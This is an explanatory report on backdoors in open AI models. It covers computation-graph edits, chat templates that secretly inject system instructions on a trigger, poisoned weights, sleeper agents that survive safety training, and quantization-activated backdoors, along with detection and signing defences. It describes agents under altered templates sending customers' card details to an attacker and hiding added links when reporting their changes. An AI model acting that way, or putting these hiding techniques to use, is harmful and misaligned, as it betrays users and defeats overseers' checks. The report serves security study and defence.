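On October 10, 2024, HiddenLayer's *A Novel Method for Implanting Codeless Backdoors in AI Models* announced ShadowLogic, a technique for making such backdoors. Earlier researchers had planted backdoors by training a model to respond to a trigger. According to SecurityWeek, HiddenLayer wanted to plant them without any training, by editing the model's computation graph. The backdoor is "codeless" because the attacker adds no Python or other ordinary program, only operations of the kind the model already uses. A scanner looking for suspicious code therefore finds none.

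The paper *ShadowLogic* applies the technique to ONNX versions of two language models, Phi-3 and Llama 3.2. The researchers added operations that detect a chosen phrase at the start of a prompt. When the phrase appears, the graph uses a vector (a list of numbers) to adjust the model's internal calculations and suppress refusals of harmful requests. This worked more than 60 percent of the time. A tester who did not know the phrase would still see the model refuse such requests.

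According to the paper, the method needs "minimal alterations to model parameters", so some alteration is still required. The added vector consists of numbers that must come from somewhere in the altered model. A user who compared only the arrays in the original model might find them all unchanged, but comparing the complete files would show that something had been added.

HiddenLayer also says that the backdoor survives fine-tuning. This is plausible, because fine-tuning changes the weights but normally leaves the operations unchanged. A company could therefore fine-tune a tampered model for its own customers' questions and still have the backdoor.

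The follow-up *Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025) goes further, claiming that a compromised model remains compromised "across conversions and modifications". That may be true of conversions that preserve the graph, but it cannot be true of all conversions. If a user copied the original arrays into a safetensors file and ran them with the transformers library's code for Llama, the added operations would be gone.

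### Looking for backdoors in graphs

Security companies now list graph backdoors among the threats they look for. JFrog's *ONNX-BACKDOOR* describes three signs of one: hidden layers that activate only under specific conditions, structures that bypass important calculations, and paths that run only for certain inputs. Someone examining the file can find these signs without guessing the trigger.

Models that haven't been tampered with also contain conditional operations, for example to handle texts of different lengths. *ShadowLogic* describes additions deliberately made to resemble standard parts of a model. A graph scanner therefore has to determine what an operation is for, much as a pickle scanner has to distinguish a harmless function call from an attack.

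If the developer has published the original weights, a user can avoid much of this difficulty by converting them to a new ONNX file with trusted software. The user can then run the new file or compare its graph with the one in the downloaded copy. Different versions of the conversion software may arrange the same calculation differently, so the comparison is most useful when the user knows which version and settings the publisher used.

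## Chat templates that change what a model is told

Altering a model's weights or computation graph takes some knowledge of how the model works. A chat template is easier to alter because it is ordinary text, and editing it can change the model's answers without changing the weights or graph.

### How a template builds the text a model reads

A language model works by continuing a piece of text, so the chat template has to prepare the whole conversation again before every reply.

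Suppose the shop from earlier examples gives its assistant the message "You answer questions about orders", and a customer writes "How are you?" *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used format from OpenAI. A template for this format writes a marker that opens a turn, the word "system", the shop's message, and a marker that closes the turn. It does the same for the customer's message, with the word "user". It then opens a third turn with the word "assistant" and leaves it for the model to complete, perhaps with "I am doing well!" If the customer writes again, the template rebuilds the whole text with the new messages at the end.

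Every finished turn has the same structure:

turn = opening marker + role + message + closing marker

Someone who edits the template can put in text of their own:

turn = opening marker + role + message + added text + closing marker

The chat window shows the customer's message and the model's reply, but not the text the template built, so the customer never sees the addition. Filters that check customers' messages for hidden instructions miss it too, because they examine the messages before the template runs.

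The added text can also strongly affect the model's behavior, because developers train models to treat the system turn as instructions from whoever runs the service and to give it priority over users' requests. The model cannot distinguish the shop's words in that turn from the template's. If a template added a sentence there about refusing refunds, the model would treat it as the shop's policy.

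Any kind of model can have this problem. Düzgün notes that models in safetensors and PyTorch formats have the same kind of template in a separate file. Researchers have concentrated on GGUF because it stores the template inside the model file and strangers repackage so many GGUF models. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories in April 2026. GGUF accounted for about 89.5 percent of the quantized models on Hugging Face.

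### An older flaw that ran code on the computer

Templates first caused alarm because a malicious one could take over the computer that loaded it. OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024) describes CVE-2024-34359, a flaw of this kind in llama-cpp-python, a library that lets Python programs run GGUF models. The flaw has a severity of 9.6 out of 10. Most templates are written in a language called Jinja2, and JFrog explains that a Jinja2 template can run any Python code unless the program confines it to a sandbox. Llama-cpp-python did not sandbox templates until version 0.2.72.

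Hugging Face soon searched more than 116,000 GGUF models for such templates (*gguf chat template exploit analysis*, 2024). About 40 percent of the models had a template, and the only dangerous one was a demonstration by the researcher who had found the flaw. Cyber Security News reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for running models on servers, later made the same mistake of processing templates without a sandbox, which led to CVE-2026-5760.

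A sandbox closes this hole but does not stop a template from adding text to a conversation, because adding text is a template's job.

### Testing altered templates on eighteen models

Ariel Fogel, of the security company Pillar Security, published the idea of using templates this way in July 2025. Fogel and colleagues then measured how well it works on eighteen models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights.

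In their main experiment, the altered template looked for a trigger phrase in the user's latest message. If the phrase was there, the template added an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Otherwise it produced exactly the same text as the original template. To separate the effect of the phrase from the effect of the template, the researchers asked each model 500 factual questions under each of four conditions:

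| | Question without the trigger | Question with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original template | 89.6% correct | Almost unchanged |
| Altered template | Almost unchanged | 14.8% correct |

In the two "almost unchanged" conditions, accuracy changed by about 2 percentage points on average and never by more than 6. Neither the phrase nor the altered template had much effect on its own.

The wrong answers were fluent and confident. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, named Sydney as the capital of Australia and Aldous Huxley as the author of *1984*. Someone who did not already know the facts would have had no reason to doubt these answers.

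The effect varied widely between models. With the trigger present, Llama 3.1 70B answered 0.2 percent of questions correctly, while Qwen3-4B still answered 67.6 percent correctly. Larger models were usually more vulnerable than smaller ones from the same family. In the Llama family, accuracy fell to 19.2 percent for the smallest model and 0.2 percent for the largest, and Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 followed the same pattern. This fits the researchers' view that models become easier to exploit this way as they get better at following instructions, though they acknowledge they have not shown that one causes the other.

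In a second experiment, the goal was to make models include an attacker's link in their answers. With the trigger present, they included a visible link 90 percent of the time on average, a link hidden from the reader 81 percent, and an encoded link 67 percent. No model produced the link in any of the other three conditions.

Fogel and colleagues also ran three of the models in four different programs (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang). Accuracy with the trigger stayed below 10 percent in every case, as one would expect, since all four programs use the template in the file to build the text. Switching to another program protects against this only if the new program ignores the file's template.

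### Agents with a hidden instruction

An altered template can do more damage when the model is an agent, which can take actions such as sending messages or running programs. Fogel and colleagues built two demonstrations. In the first, a shopping agent bought items from an imitation online store. In all four trials with the trigger, it sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three trials without the trigger. In the second, a coding agent building a web application added a link to a script on the researchers' server and didn't mention the link when it explained its changes.

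The researchers then used two public benchmarks to measure how often an agent carries out an attacker's goal. AgentDojo covers tasks in banking, office work, messaging and travel. In Agent Security Bench, the attacker wants the agent to choose a particular tool.

| Model | AgentDojo, with trigger | Agent Security Bench, altered template without trigger | Agent Security Bench, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
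| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 7.0% | 15.8% |

Without the trigger, no model's rate on AgentDojo was above 0.8 percent. GPT-OSS-20B's rate of 33.5 percent on the other benchmark overstates the template's effect, because the model chose the attacker's tool 15 percent of the time anyway.

Qwen3-8B was much harder to hijack. It writes a long chain of reasoning before it acts, which the researchers read to find out why the attack failed on AgentDojo. The model rarely refused the added instruction. In about 46 percent of the failures, it concentrated on the user's task and ignored the instruction. In another 28 percent, it reached its length limit before it finished reasoning. In 15 percent, it tried to do what the attacker wanted but got an account number wrong.

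Fogel and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-8B's low rate is a side effect of how the model reasons and does not show that it is safer. They also gave the other two models a more explicit version of the instruction, so the three rates on AgentDojo are not strictly comparable. In every successful attack on Qwen3-8B, the model mentioned the added instruction in its reasoning before acting on it, so a defender monitoring that reasoning could have noticed the attack.

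The benchmarks come with defenses against hidden instructions in emails, web pages and tool descriptions. Most made almost no difference here, because the template had put its instruction in the system turn. One defense reduced Mistral-8B's rate on Agent Security Bench from 83.0 to 36.2 percent, but the agent then failed all of its ordinary tasks.

### How BadTemplate differs

Wang and colleagues developed a similar attack and tested it on six open and three closed models. The models sorted sentences into categories, and the attacker's goal was to make them choose a particular category whenever a trigger word or sentence appeared. The attack succeeded up to 100 percent of the time. They expected word triggers to work better and sentence triggers to be harder to notice.

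The results for closed models provide less evidence about tampering with files, because normally only the company that runs a closed model can change its template. These tests mainly show that the models would follow such an instruction if they received one.

The two attacks also leave different evidence. In Fogel and colleagues' version, the template checks for the trigger and adds an instruction only if the trigger is present. In BadTemplate, the template always adds the instruction, and the model has to detect the trigger. Anyone who reads the finished text of a single conversation will therefore find BadTemplate's instruction, but will find the instruction from Fogel and colleagues' version only if that conversation contains the trigger.

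### Looking for altered templates on Hugging Face

The first large search of chat templates after Fogel's 2025 article found nothing malicious. In January 2026 Hugging Face listed 156,838 GGUF models. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson describes collecting their templates for the software company Splunk. After duplicates were removed, about 50 templates seemed worth reading. Some differed from the template on the model's web page, but only in style or to suit a particular program.

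*Canary*, an anonymous audit of 185,000 GGUF models, reports 24 dangerous templates. Twenty contained code meant to run on the host computer, and four changed what the model was told. The audit does not establish who made these four or whether they harmed anyone. The repository in its main example has "test" in its name, so it may have been an experiment.

The intent behind five models that Düzgün found on November 26, 2026 is much clearer. Düzgün, who publishes as Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan covered 572,184 templates, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). The five malicious models were all GGUF files and came from two accounts.

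One account ran a campaign to install a trojan on Windows computers. It published two models on November 22 and 24 with the trojan hidden in the files, but loading the models did not start it. The chat templates were harmless until November 26, when the account replaced them with ones that made the models begin every reply with a command. Running the command would start the trojan, which could steal browser passwords, target cryptocurrency wallets, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam.

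The second account targeted agents that can run commands. It published three identical copies of a small model. When a user's message contained a trigger, the model's template added a false system instruction to download and run a program. This would work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run the program. Düzgün could not recover the program, so nobody has reported what it did.

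The five models had 2,428 downloads by November 27. Düzgün's article calls these "2400+ Victims" in its title, but its text explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. A download did no harm unless the user ran the command or let an agent run it. The two trojan models account for 1,946 of the downloads, and their copies from before November 26 lacked the altered template. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the number of infected computers is unknown.

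### Behavioral tampering as a route into the computer

In the two campaigns Düzgün reported, attackers altered what models wrote or did by changing the text given to them. They did this through files that anyone could download, and they did not need to change any weights. None of the earlier reports of malicious files on Hugging Face described a model that gave altered answers.

These campaigns still aimed to get into the computer, and they used a changed model to get code onto it. Sleepy Pickle instead ran code on the host to change a model. GGUF's data-only weights gave no protection, since the user or the agent would run the command.

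The trojan campaign also shows how quickly a check can go out of date. Someone who tested either model on November 25 would have seen normal answers, but if their software then fetched the latest version, they would have received the altered template within two days.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one researcher. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) and ThreatRoundup mainly summarize Düzgün's report. KIberblick confirmed that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29. It also found a copy of one model still available in Ollama's library, with 173 downloads. The copy's hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, matched the one Düzgün published. KIberblick did not download the model or repeat the analysis of the trojan.

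Faisal reports 226,310 GGUF repositories, so the scan found roughly one malicious repository in 45,000. This is a minimum, because an automated search can miss a template whose author has disguised its purpose.

### Comparing, signing and reading templates

A user can compare the template in a downloaded file with the one the model's original developer published. This is often possible even when the weights can no longer be compared, because quantization changes the weights but gives no particular reason to change the template. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that shows any differences line by line. Their own alterations needed fewer than ten lines, in templates that can run to hundreds of lines.

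A comparison of chat templates has to use the template in the downloaded file, because the one on the model's Hugging Face page may be different, as Fogel (2025) warns in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*.

Many differences are harmless, because people edit templates to suit a particular program or to add their company's own instructions. Fogel and colleagues therefore think that flagging every difference across a whole hub would cause too many false alarms. A company that wants to use one model has an easier task, because someone can read the few changed lines and ask what they are for. ThreatRoundup suggests going further and having the program use a template the company has reviewed instead of the one in the file. This removes the danger from altered templates, but not from altered weights.

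Fogel also recommends that publishers sign their models and that companies keep a list of approved templates. A signature can show that a template is unaltered but not that it is harmless. Keeping a list seems practical, because in April 2026 Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct templates in all the GGUF files on Hugging Face. At ten minutes each, one person could read them in about 520 hours, or 13 working weeks.

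Another approach is to inspect the finished text that a template produces. The PyPI page for *ggufdoctor* describes a tool that runs a template on a fixed set of conversations and compares the results with those of the original model's template. This should expose an instruction that is always present, as in BadTemplate, but it will probably miss one that depends on a trigger, because the fixed conversations are unlikely to contain the trigger. A company could instead record the finished text of its real conversations. That would capture a triggered instruction, but possibly only after the model had acted on it.

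Automated detection is still weak. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the altered models that Fogel and colleagues uploaded, and antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the five models that Düzgün found. Wang and colleagues asked a language model to judge templates, but it detected only a small fraction of the malicious ones. Fogel and colleagues propose searching for templates that check a user's words and then add instructions. They say this would have caught their own examples but expect careful attackers to evade it.

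### Who is responsible for checking

Pillar Security reported the problem to Hugging Face on June 6, 2025. A week later, Hugging Face replied that the problem was a matter of how the site displays templates, not a vulnerability. The company planned no immediate changes but said it would consider the issue in future designs. LM Studio, which makes a popular program for running models locally, replied the same day it received the report, saying that users are responsible for choosing models they trust. Neither company had committed to a fix when Fogel and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper.

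Hugging Face disabled Düzgün's five models for breaking its content policy, but by then people had downloaded them 2,807 times, according to a later count by Faisal. LM Studio expects a lot of users in its answer, given Fogel's finding that its screen for choosing models did not display the template.

### Templates that carry safety instructions

Fogel and colleagues point out that a template can also make a model safer. They wrote templates that remove fake turn markers from users' messages and label those messages as untrusted. They tested one model from each of the seven families on 100 jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model break its rules.

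On average, the models refused 61 percent of the jailbreaks with no added protection, 67 percent with a safety message in the system turn, 69 percent with the safety template, and 73 percent with both. They refused almost no harmless questions. The template's advantage over an ordinary safety message is small for a test of this size, and the results varied by model. The template alone did not raise Mistral-8B's refusal rate, and Llama 3.1 refused fewer jailbreaks with both protections than with either one.

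These safety templates protect against users, and would not help if the template itself came from an attacker. They also make altered templates harder to police, because a safety template adds hidden text to every conversation, just as BadTemplate does. Removing a safety template could also make a model less safe without adding any suspicious text, and only a comparison with the approved version would reveal the change.

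## Backdoors stored in the weights themselves

A person can read a chat template in ten minutes and ask what each line is for, but nobody can review the 1.2 billion weights in Llama 3.2 1B that way, whatever file format stores them.

A loader can check an array's size, but not whether its numbers are the ones the developer approved. Almost every pattern of 32 bits is a valid number, so a file still loads normally after someone changes a weight from 0.70 to −0.70.

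A backdoor that an attacker trains into the weights contains no malicious code for scanners to find. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats this attack, called poisoning, as a separate problem from malware in model files.

### A model with one false fact

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin, two employees of the company Mithril Security, altered GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. They uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under a publisher name that left one letter out of "EleutherAI". They explain in *PoisonGPT* that they wanted to show how easily a false model could enter the supply chain.

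The altered model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1 percent. Huynh and Hardouin concluded that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. They are probably right, but ToxiGen is a weak test of the claim. It doesn't cover space travel, so it could not reveal whether the edit had also made the model less accurate on related facts, such as Gagarin's real flight.

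The demonstration also doesn't show how many people would have been fooled. According to the AI Incident Database, the repository's page warned that the model was not from the real EleutherAI and was only for research, though it didn't mention the false answer. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril Security announced what it had done. Mithril Security had a commercial interest in the problem because it was about to launch a tool for proving where models come from.

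PoisonGPT had no hidden trigger. Anyone who asked about the moon landing could get the false answer, so a tester who happened to ask would have caught it.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

A company that suspects a backdoor might hope to remove it by training the model further. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers led by Anthropic tested this on language models they had trained with two kinds of backdoor. One model wrote secure code but inserted security flaws when the prompt gave a later year. The other answered helpfully but repeated a hostile sentence when the prompt contained a trigger. Both imitate a system that behaves well in testing and badly once people are using it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) later recreated both backdoors.

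The Anthropic researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded good behavior, and searched for prompts that caused bad behavior to train against it. The backdoors survived all three, and the last method, adversarial training, sometimes made matters worse. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that it could teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behavior better and made the model look safer than it was.

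Safety training corrects behavior that appears during training, so it doesn't correct a backdoor whose trigger never appears there. The same is true of fine-tuning on questions from a shop's own customers.

The result does not show that every backdoor is permanent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites later work that disturbs a model's internal calculations during training instead of searching for bad prompts. In the models tested, this method removed backdoors more successfully and did not require knowing the trigger.

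### Models that misbehave only after quantization

A backdoor can be triggered by a change to the model as well as by text in the prompt. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a backdoor that becomes active when someone fine-tunes the model. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that quantizing a model to GGUF can also activate a backdoor.

Quantization rounds weights, so different models can have the same quantized version. With the scale of 0.1 from the first section's example, any weight between 0.05 and 0.15 is stored as 1. A full-precision model therefore doesn't have to behave like its quantized version.

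In the attack that Egashira and colleagues studied, someone publishes a full-precision model that passes its tests. An honest stranger converts it to GGUF, and users download the result. The researchers tried this with three models and nine GGUF types. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B with a common 4-bit type:

| | Original model, full precision | Altered model, full precision | Altered model, 4-bit |
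|---|---|---|---|
| Code samples with no detected security flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers mentioning a chosen brand | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

At full precision, the altered model wrote safer code than the original, so a careful tester might have preferred it. After quantization, it wrote insecure code, but a test of general ability would have shown little sign of the change. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 65.7 to 64.6.

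Repeating the conversion and comparing the results also fails to expose the attack. The second conversion would produce the same harmful file, because the converter worked correctly the first time. Testing the full-precision model doesn't help either, so the shop has to test the quantized file it will run.

Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them can disrupt the attack. For Llama 3.1 8B, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 restored the original level of code security, while 0.001 began to make the model worse. Qwen2.5 3B needed 0.001. The right noise level therefore depends on the model, and Egashira and colleagues found it only by trying several levels.

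The attack carried over only partly to two other quantization methods. In a small Qwen model, the share of secure code fell to 13.0 percent with one method and 42.6 percent with the other. But the brand name the attack was meant to insert appeared in only slightly more than 1 percent of answers.

### Removing a model's refusals

Egashira and colleagues also used quantization to undo safety training. The original Llama 3.2 1B complied with 20.0 percent of their jailbreak prompts. Their altered version complied with 4.3 percent at full precision and 92.0 percent when quantized to 4 bits. Across four small models, the 4-bit rate ranged from 75.0 to 93.7 percent, while the models still answered harmless questions and scored about as well as before on MMLU.

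People also openly publish "uncensored" copies of popular open-weight models, which users download because they want a model that refuses less. These copies are good evidence that changing a model's weights can undo its safety training and still leave it useful. Someone could publish the same weights under an ordinary name, and a user who asked only harmless questions might never notice.

### Malware stored among the weights

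Weights can also hide ordinary malware, which is a different problem from a backdoor. In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) put 36.9 megabytes of malware into a 178-megabyte image recognition model. The model lost less than 1 percent of its accuracy, and no antivirus program on the scanning site VirusTotal flagged it.

The malware's bytes slightly altered the model's weights but did not give the model any new behavior. The malware can do harm only if a separate program extracts and runs it, so the threat is to the host machine rather than to the model's behavior. The experiment does show that a model can still score well on accuracy when its file contains malware equal to about a fifth of the model's size, so a good score is weak evidence that a file is clean.

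### What cryptography proves about undetectable backdoors

Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company could build in a secret way to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details in it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether the bank could ever detect this backdoor.

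They define the problem precisely. Honest training produces a classifier *h*, which answers +1 or −1. The attacker produces another classifier, *h*′, and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can make a small change to any input *x*, giving a new input *x*′ for which the answer flips:

*h*′(*x*′) = −*h*′(*x*)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish *h*′ from *h* noticeably better than guessing. Goldwasser and colleagues prove two results, which differ in what the bank can see.

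In the first case, the bank can only submit applications and look at the answers. An attacker can then add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. These are called one-way functions. Only inputs that contain a valid digital signature trigger the backdoor, and nobody can forge a signature without the key. Even a bank that could read the weights would be unable to find an input that triggers the backdoor, but it might notice the part of the model that checks signatures, which this construction does not hide.

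In the second case, the bank sees every weight and all the training data. The proof for this case covers only two simple kinds of network. Each has a single hidden layer of random weights that stay fixed while training adjusts the output layer. The attacker draws those random weights from a distribution that contains a secret pattern but looks like ordinary randomness. For one kind of network, finding the pattern would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. For the other, it would require finding a hidden cluster of connected points in a large random graph, which researchers also believe is hard.

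Goldwasser and colleagues write that under standard assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This means that no efficient detector can work on every classifier, though some detectors may still catch some backdoors.

The second result also concerns networks very different from language models, which have many layers and adjust all of them during training. The researchers call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. They do prove that an attacker can rewrite any network so that the usual training method has no effect on it, which would preserve a signature-based backdoor. But a user who tried to fine-tune that network would probably become suspicious when nothing changed.

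### Backdoors that a model learns from examples

Most backdoors in language models come from poisoned training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if the attacker's rule enters the model only through the labels on that data, it cannot have the protection that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. The argument is short:

1. The attacker trains a model on examples with and without the trigger, and the model then follows the rule on new inputs.
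2. The training procedure is therefore a way to learn the rule from examples.
3. A defender who has as many labeled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well.
4. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails as well, and the backdoor doesn't work.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's models followed it with 86 to 94 percent accuracy on new inputs, and the defender's models identified triggers with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. When the rule came from a problem used in cryptography, both sides scored about 50 percent, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had partly memorized their training examples without learning the rule.

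The proof is less reassuring for someone who has just downloaded a model, because the defender needs representative examples of the trigger and a new user has none. It also doesn't cover attackers who write the backdoor directly into the weights. Kaneko cites researchers who have built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. An attacker who can replace a finished model file could do the same.

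### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gets the model to repeat text that it memorized during training. Backdoored models memorize their poisoned examples especially well, so the trigger often appears in this text.
2. It collects pieces of text that keep recurring.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger inside the model. For example, a trigger tends to make the output much more predictable.
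4. It takes the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor. It detected 36 of 41 models that were trained to produce a fixed sentence and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights.

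Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 percent of clean models would have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 13.

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the scanner assumes no knowledge of what the backdoor does. That is true of the first three steps, but in the fourth they used one measure for models that repeat a sentence and another for models that write insecure code. To find a backdoor that denies refunds, someone would probably have to think to measure how the model answers refund requests.

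*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) raises doubts about the first step, because only one of 512 free outputs from a model with a different backdoor was related to that backdoor. This test did not use the full scanner, which prompts models differently. The one related output stood out when the researchers compared the model's internal activity with another model's, so a second model may help where one is available.

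Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defenses. The scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, and it can't examine models whose weights are secret.

### Harder tests

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, trained about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights each, to compare ways of finding triggers. They assumed that the defender knows which behavior to worry about but has no training data and no clean copy of the model.

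The simplest method did best. The researchers added about 24,000 candidate words and word fragments, one at a time, to about 150 test prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the bad behavior. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

These results are more favorable than a real search would be, because the researchers always included the trigger among the candidates. The method also becomes impractical for longer triggers. Testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million answers, and those candidates form 576 million possible pairs. The method would find nothing in one group of models, which had no special trigger word and produced negative text about a particular person whenever that person came up.

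More sophisticated searches, which use the model's own calculations to construct a prompt, never recovered the trigger and instead found jailbreaks that would work even without a backdoor. In one model, the trigger ranked first, but the ranking was meaningless because 97 percent of random candidates produced the bad behavior. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false leads by measuring how strongly each candidate suppressed the part of the model responsible for its normal behavior. They still concluded that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

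The trading firm Jane Street set a similar challenge for the public. It put backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, and into a much smaller warm-up model. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that contestants received the complete weights and could look at the models' internal activity. About 15 people solved the warm-up, according to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. Three fully solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two. The contestants knew that every model had a backdoor, whereas someone choosing a model from a hub doesn't know whether it has one.

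### Looking at a model's internal activity

Some methods try to catch a backdoor at the moment it activates. One uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity while it works. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99 percent. AUROC is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. The researchers could train these probes without knowing the trigger.

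A probe could therefore monitor the shop's assistant while customers use it. It is less useful for checking a model before deployment, because it has nothing to detect until someone enters the trigger. Researchers also built the sleeper agents specifically for study, and a backdoor from another source might produce different internal activity.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines harmless backdoors that make a model switch from English to French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but these features did not always control the switch. Finding where a model recognizes a trigger is therefore not enough to disable the backdoor. The study also began with known triggers.

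Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the harder task of working back from a known bad behavior to an unknown trigger. They looked for triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year, rather than arbitrary strings. Their methods worked on simple backdoors made for the experiment but failed in more realistic settings.

Image generators have the same problem, because people share small files of extra weights that teach a generator a new style or subject. *TokenScanner* (2026) presents a backdoor detector for these files, which caught 96.55 percent of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 10.95 percent of the clean ones. That false alarm rate is too high for scanning a whole hub, where few files are likely to have backdoors.

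### Attackers who know the detector

Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) describes a way to find part of a backdoor's trigger without running the model. The method worked on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, but it failed on all 16 backdoors in a test where the attacker knew how it worked. The backdoors that evaded detection still worked every time in a test group of eight models.

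Most of the other detection rates were measured on backdoors that were not designed to evade the detector being tested, so the detectors would probably catch fewer backdoors made by a determined attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only nearly match its trigger, which would remove one of their scanner's advantages. A user who has the developer's original weights can rule out later changes more simply, by checking that their copy is identical to the original.

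## Hashes, signatures and checks on the running model

A user can check whether a downloaded model matches the developer's version without having the developer's file. The developer publishes the file's hash, a short code that a program computes from all the bytes in a file. The user computes the hash of the downloaded copy. If the two hashes match, the files are the same.

### What a matching hash shows

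SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a code of 256 bits. Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, writes the check as an equation. If *A* is the approved file, *A*′ the downloaded one and *H* the hash function, the copy passes when

*H*(*A*′) = *H*(*A*)

Changing a weight from 0.70 to −0.70 alters only one bit of a safetensors file, but the file's hash is then completely different.

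*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) lists two properties that a hash function needs. It must be infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash, and infeasible to find an input that produces a given hash. An attacker therefore cannot keep adjusting a tampered model until its hash matches the original's. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible outputs, too many for an attacker to find a match by guessing.

The comparison is only as reliable as the published hash. If a hub shows the hash on the same page as the file, an intruder who replaces the file can replace the hash too. Dhekne's tool, Modelstamp, can protect the hash with a secret key shared by the publisher and the user. But anyone who can check a record with this key can also forge one, and Modelstamp accepted such a forgery in testing, as Dhekne had expected. It also accepted a replay, in which an attacker restores an older file along with its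 genuine record.

A digital signature prevents this kind of forgery. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key but cannot use that key to create a new signature. An attacker can still replay an older version of the model, because its signature remains valid. To avoid an outdated model, a user must also know which version to expect.

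### Signing a model with many files

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software on April 4, 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that deploys it, and that users of a public hub had no way to tell whether an uploaded model was the one its developer meant to release. The software works with models in any file format. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out a standard format for the signatures.

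The publisher does the first four of these steps and the user does the last two:

1. Compute the hash of every file in the model, including the configuration, tokenizer and any separate chat template.
2. Put the hashes in a list.
3. Sign the list with a private key, so that one signature covers the whole model.
4. Save the list and the signature in a separate file, leaving the model's own files unchanged.
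5. Before loading the model, check the signature on the list and confirm that it belongs to the expected publisher.
6. Compute the hashes of the downloaded files and compare them with the list.

If someone edits one line of a separate chat template, step 6 fails, even though the weights are unchanged. If the attacker also corrects the template's hash in the list, step 5 fails instead. An added file, such as a malicious Python script, has no hash on the list, so the checking program has to reject any file not on it.

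Dhekne stresses that the check must come before loading. Loading a pickle file can run an attacker's code, which may then be able to change the result of a later check.

### Signing with an account instead of a lasting key

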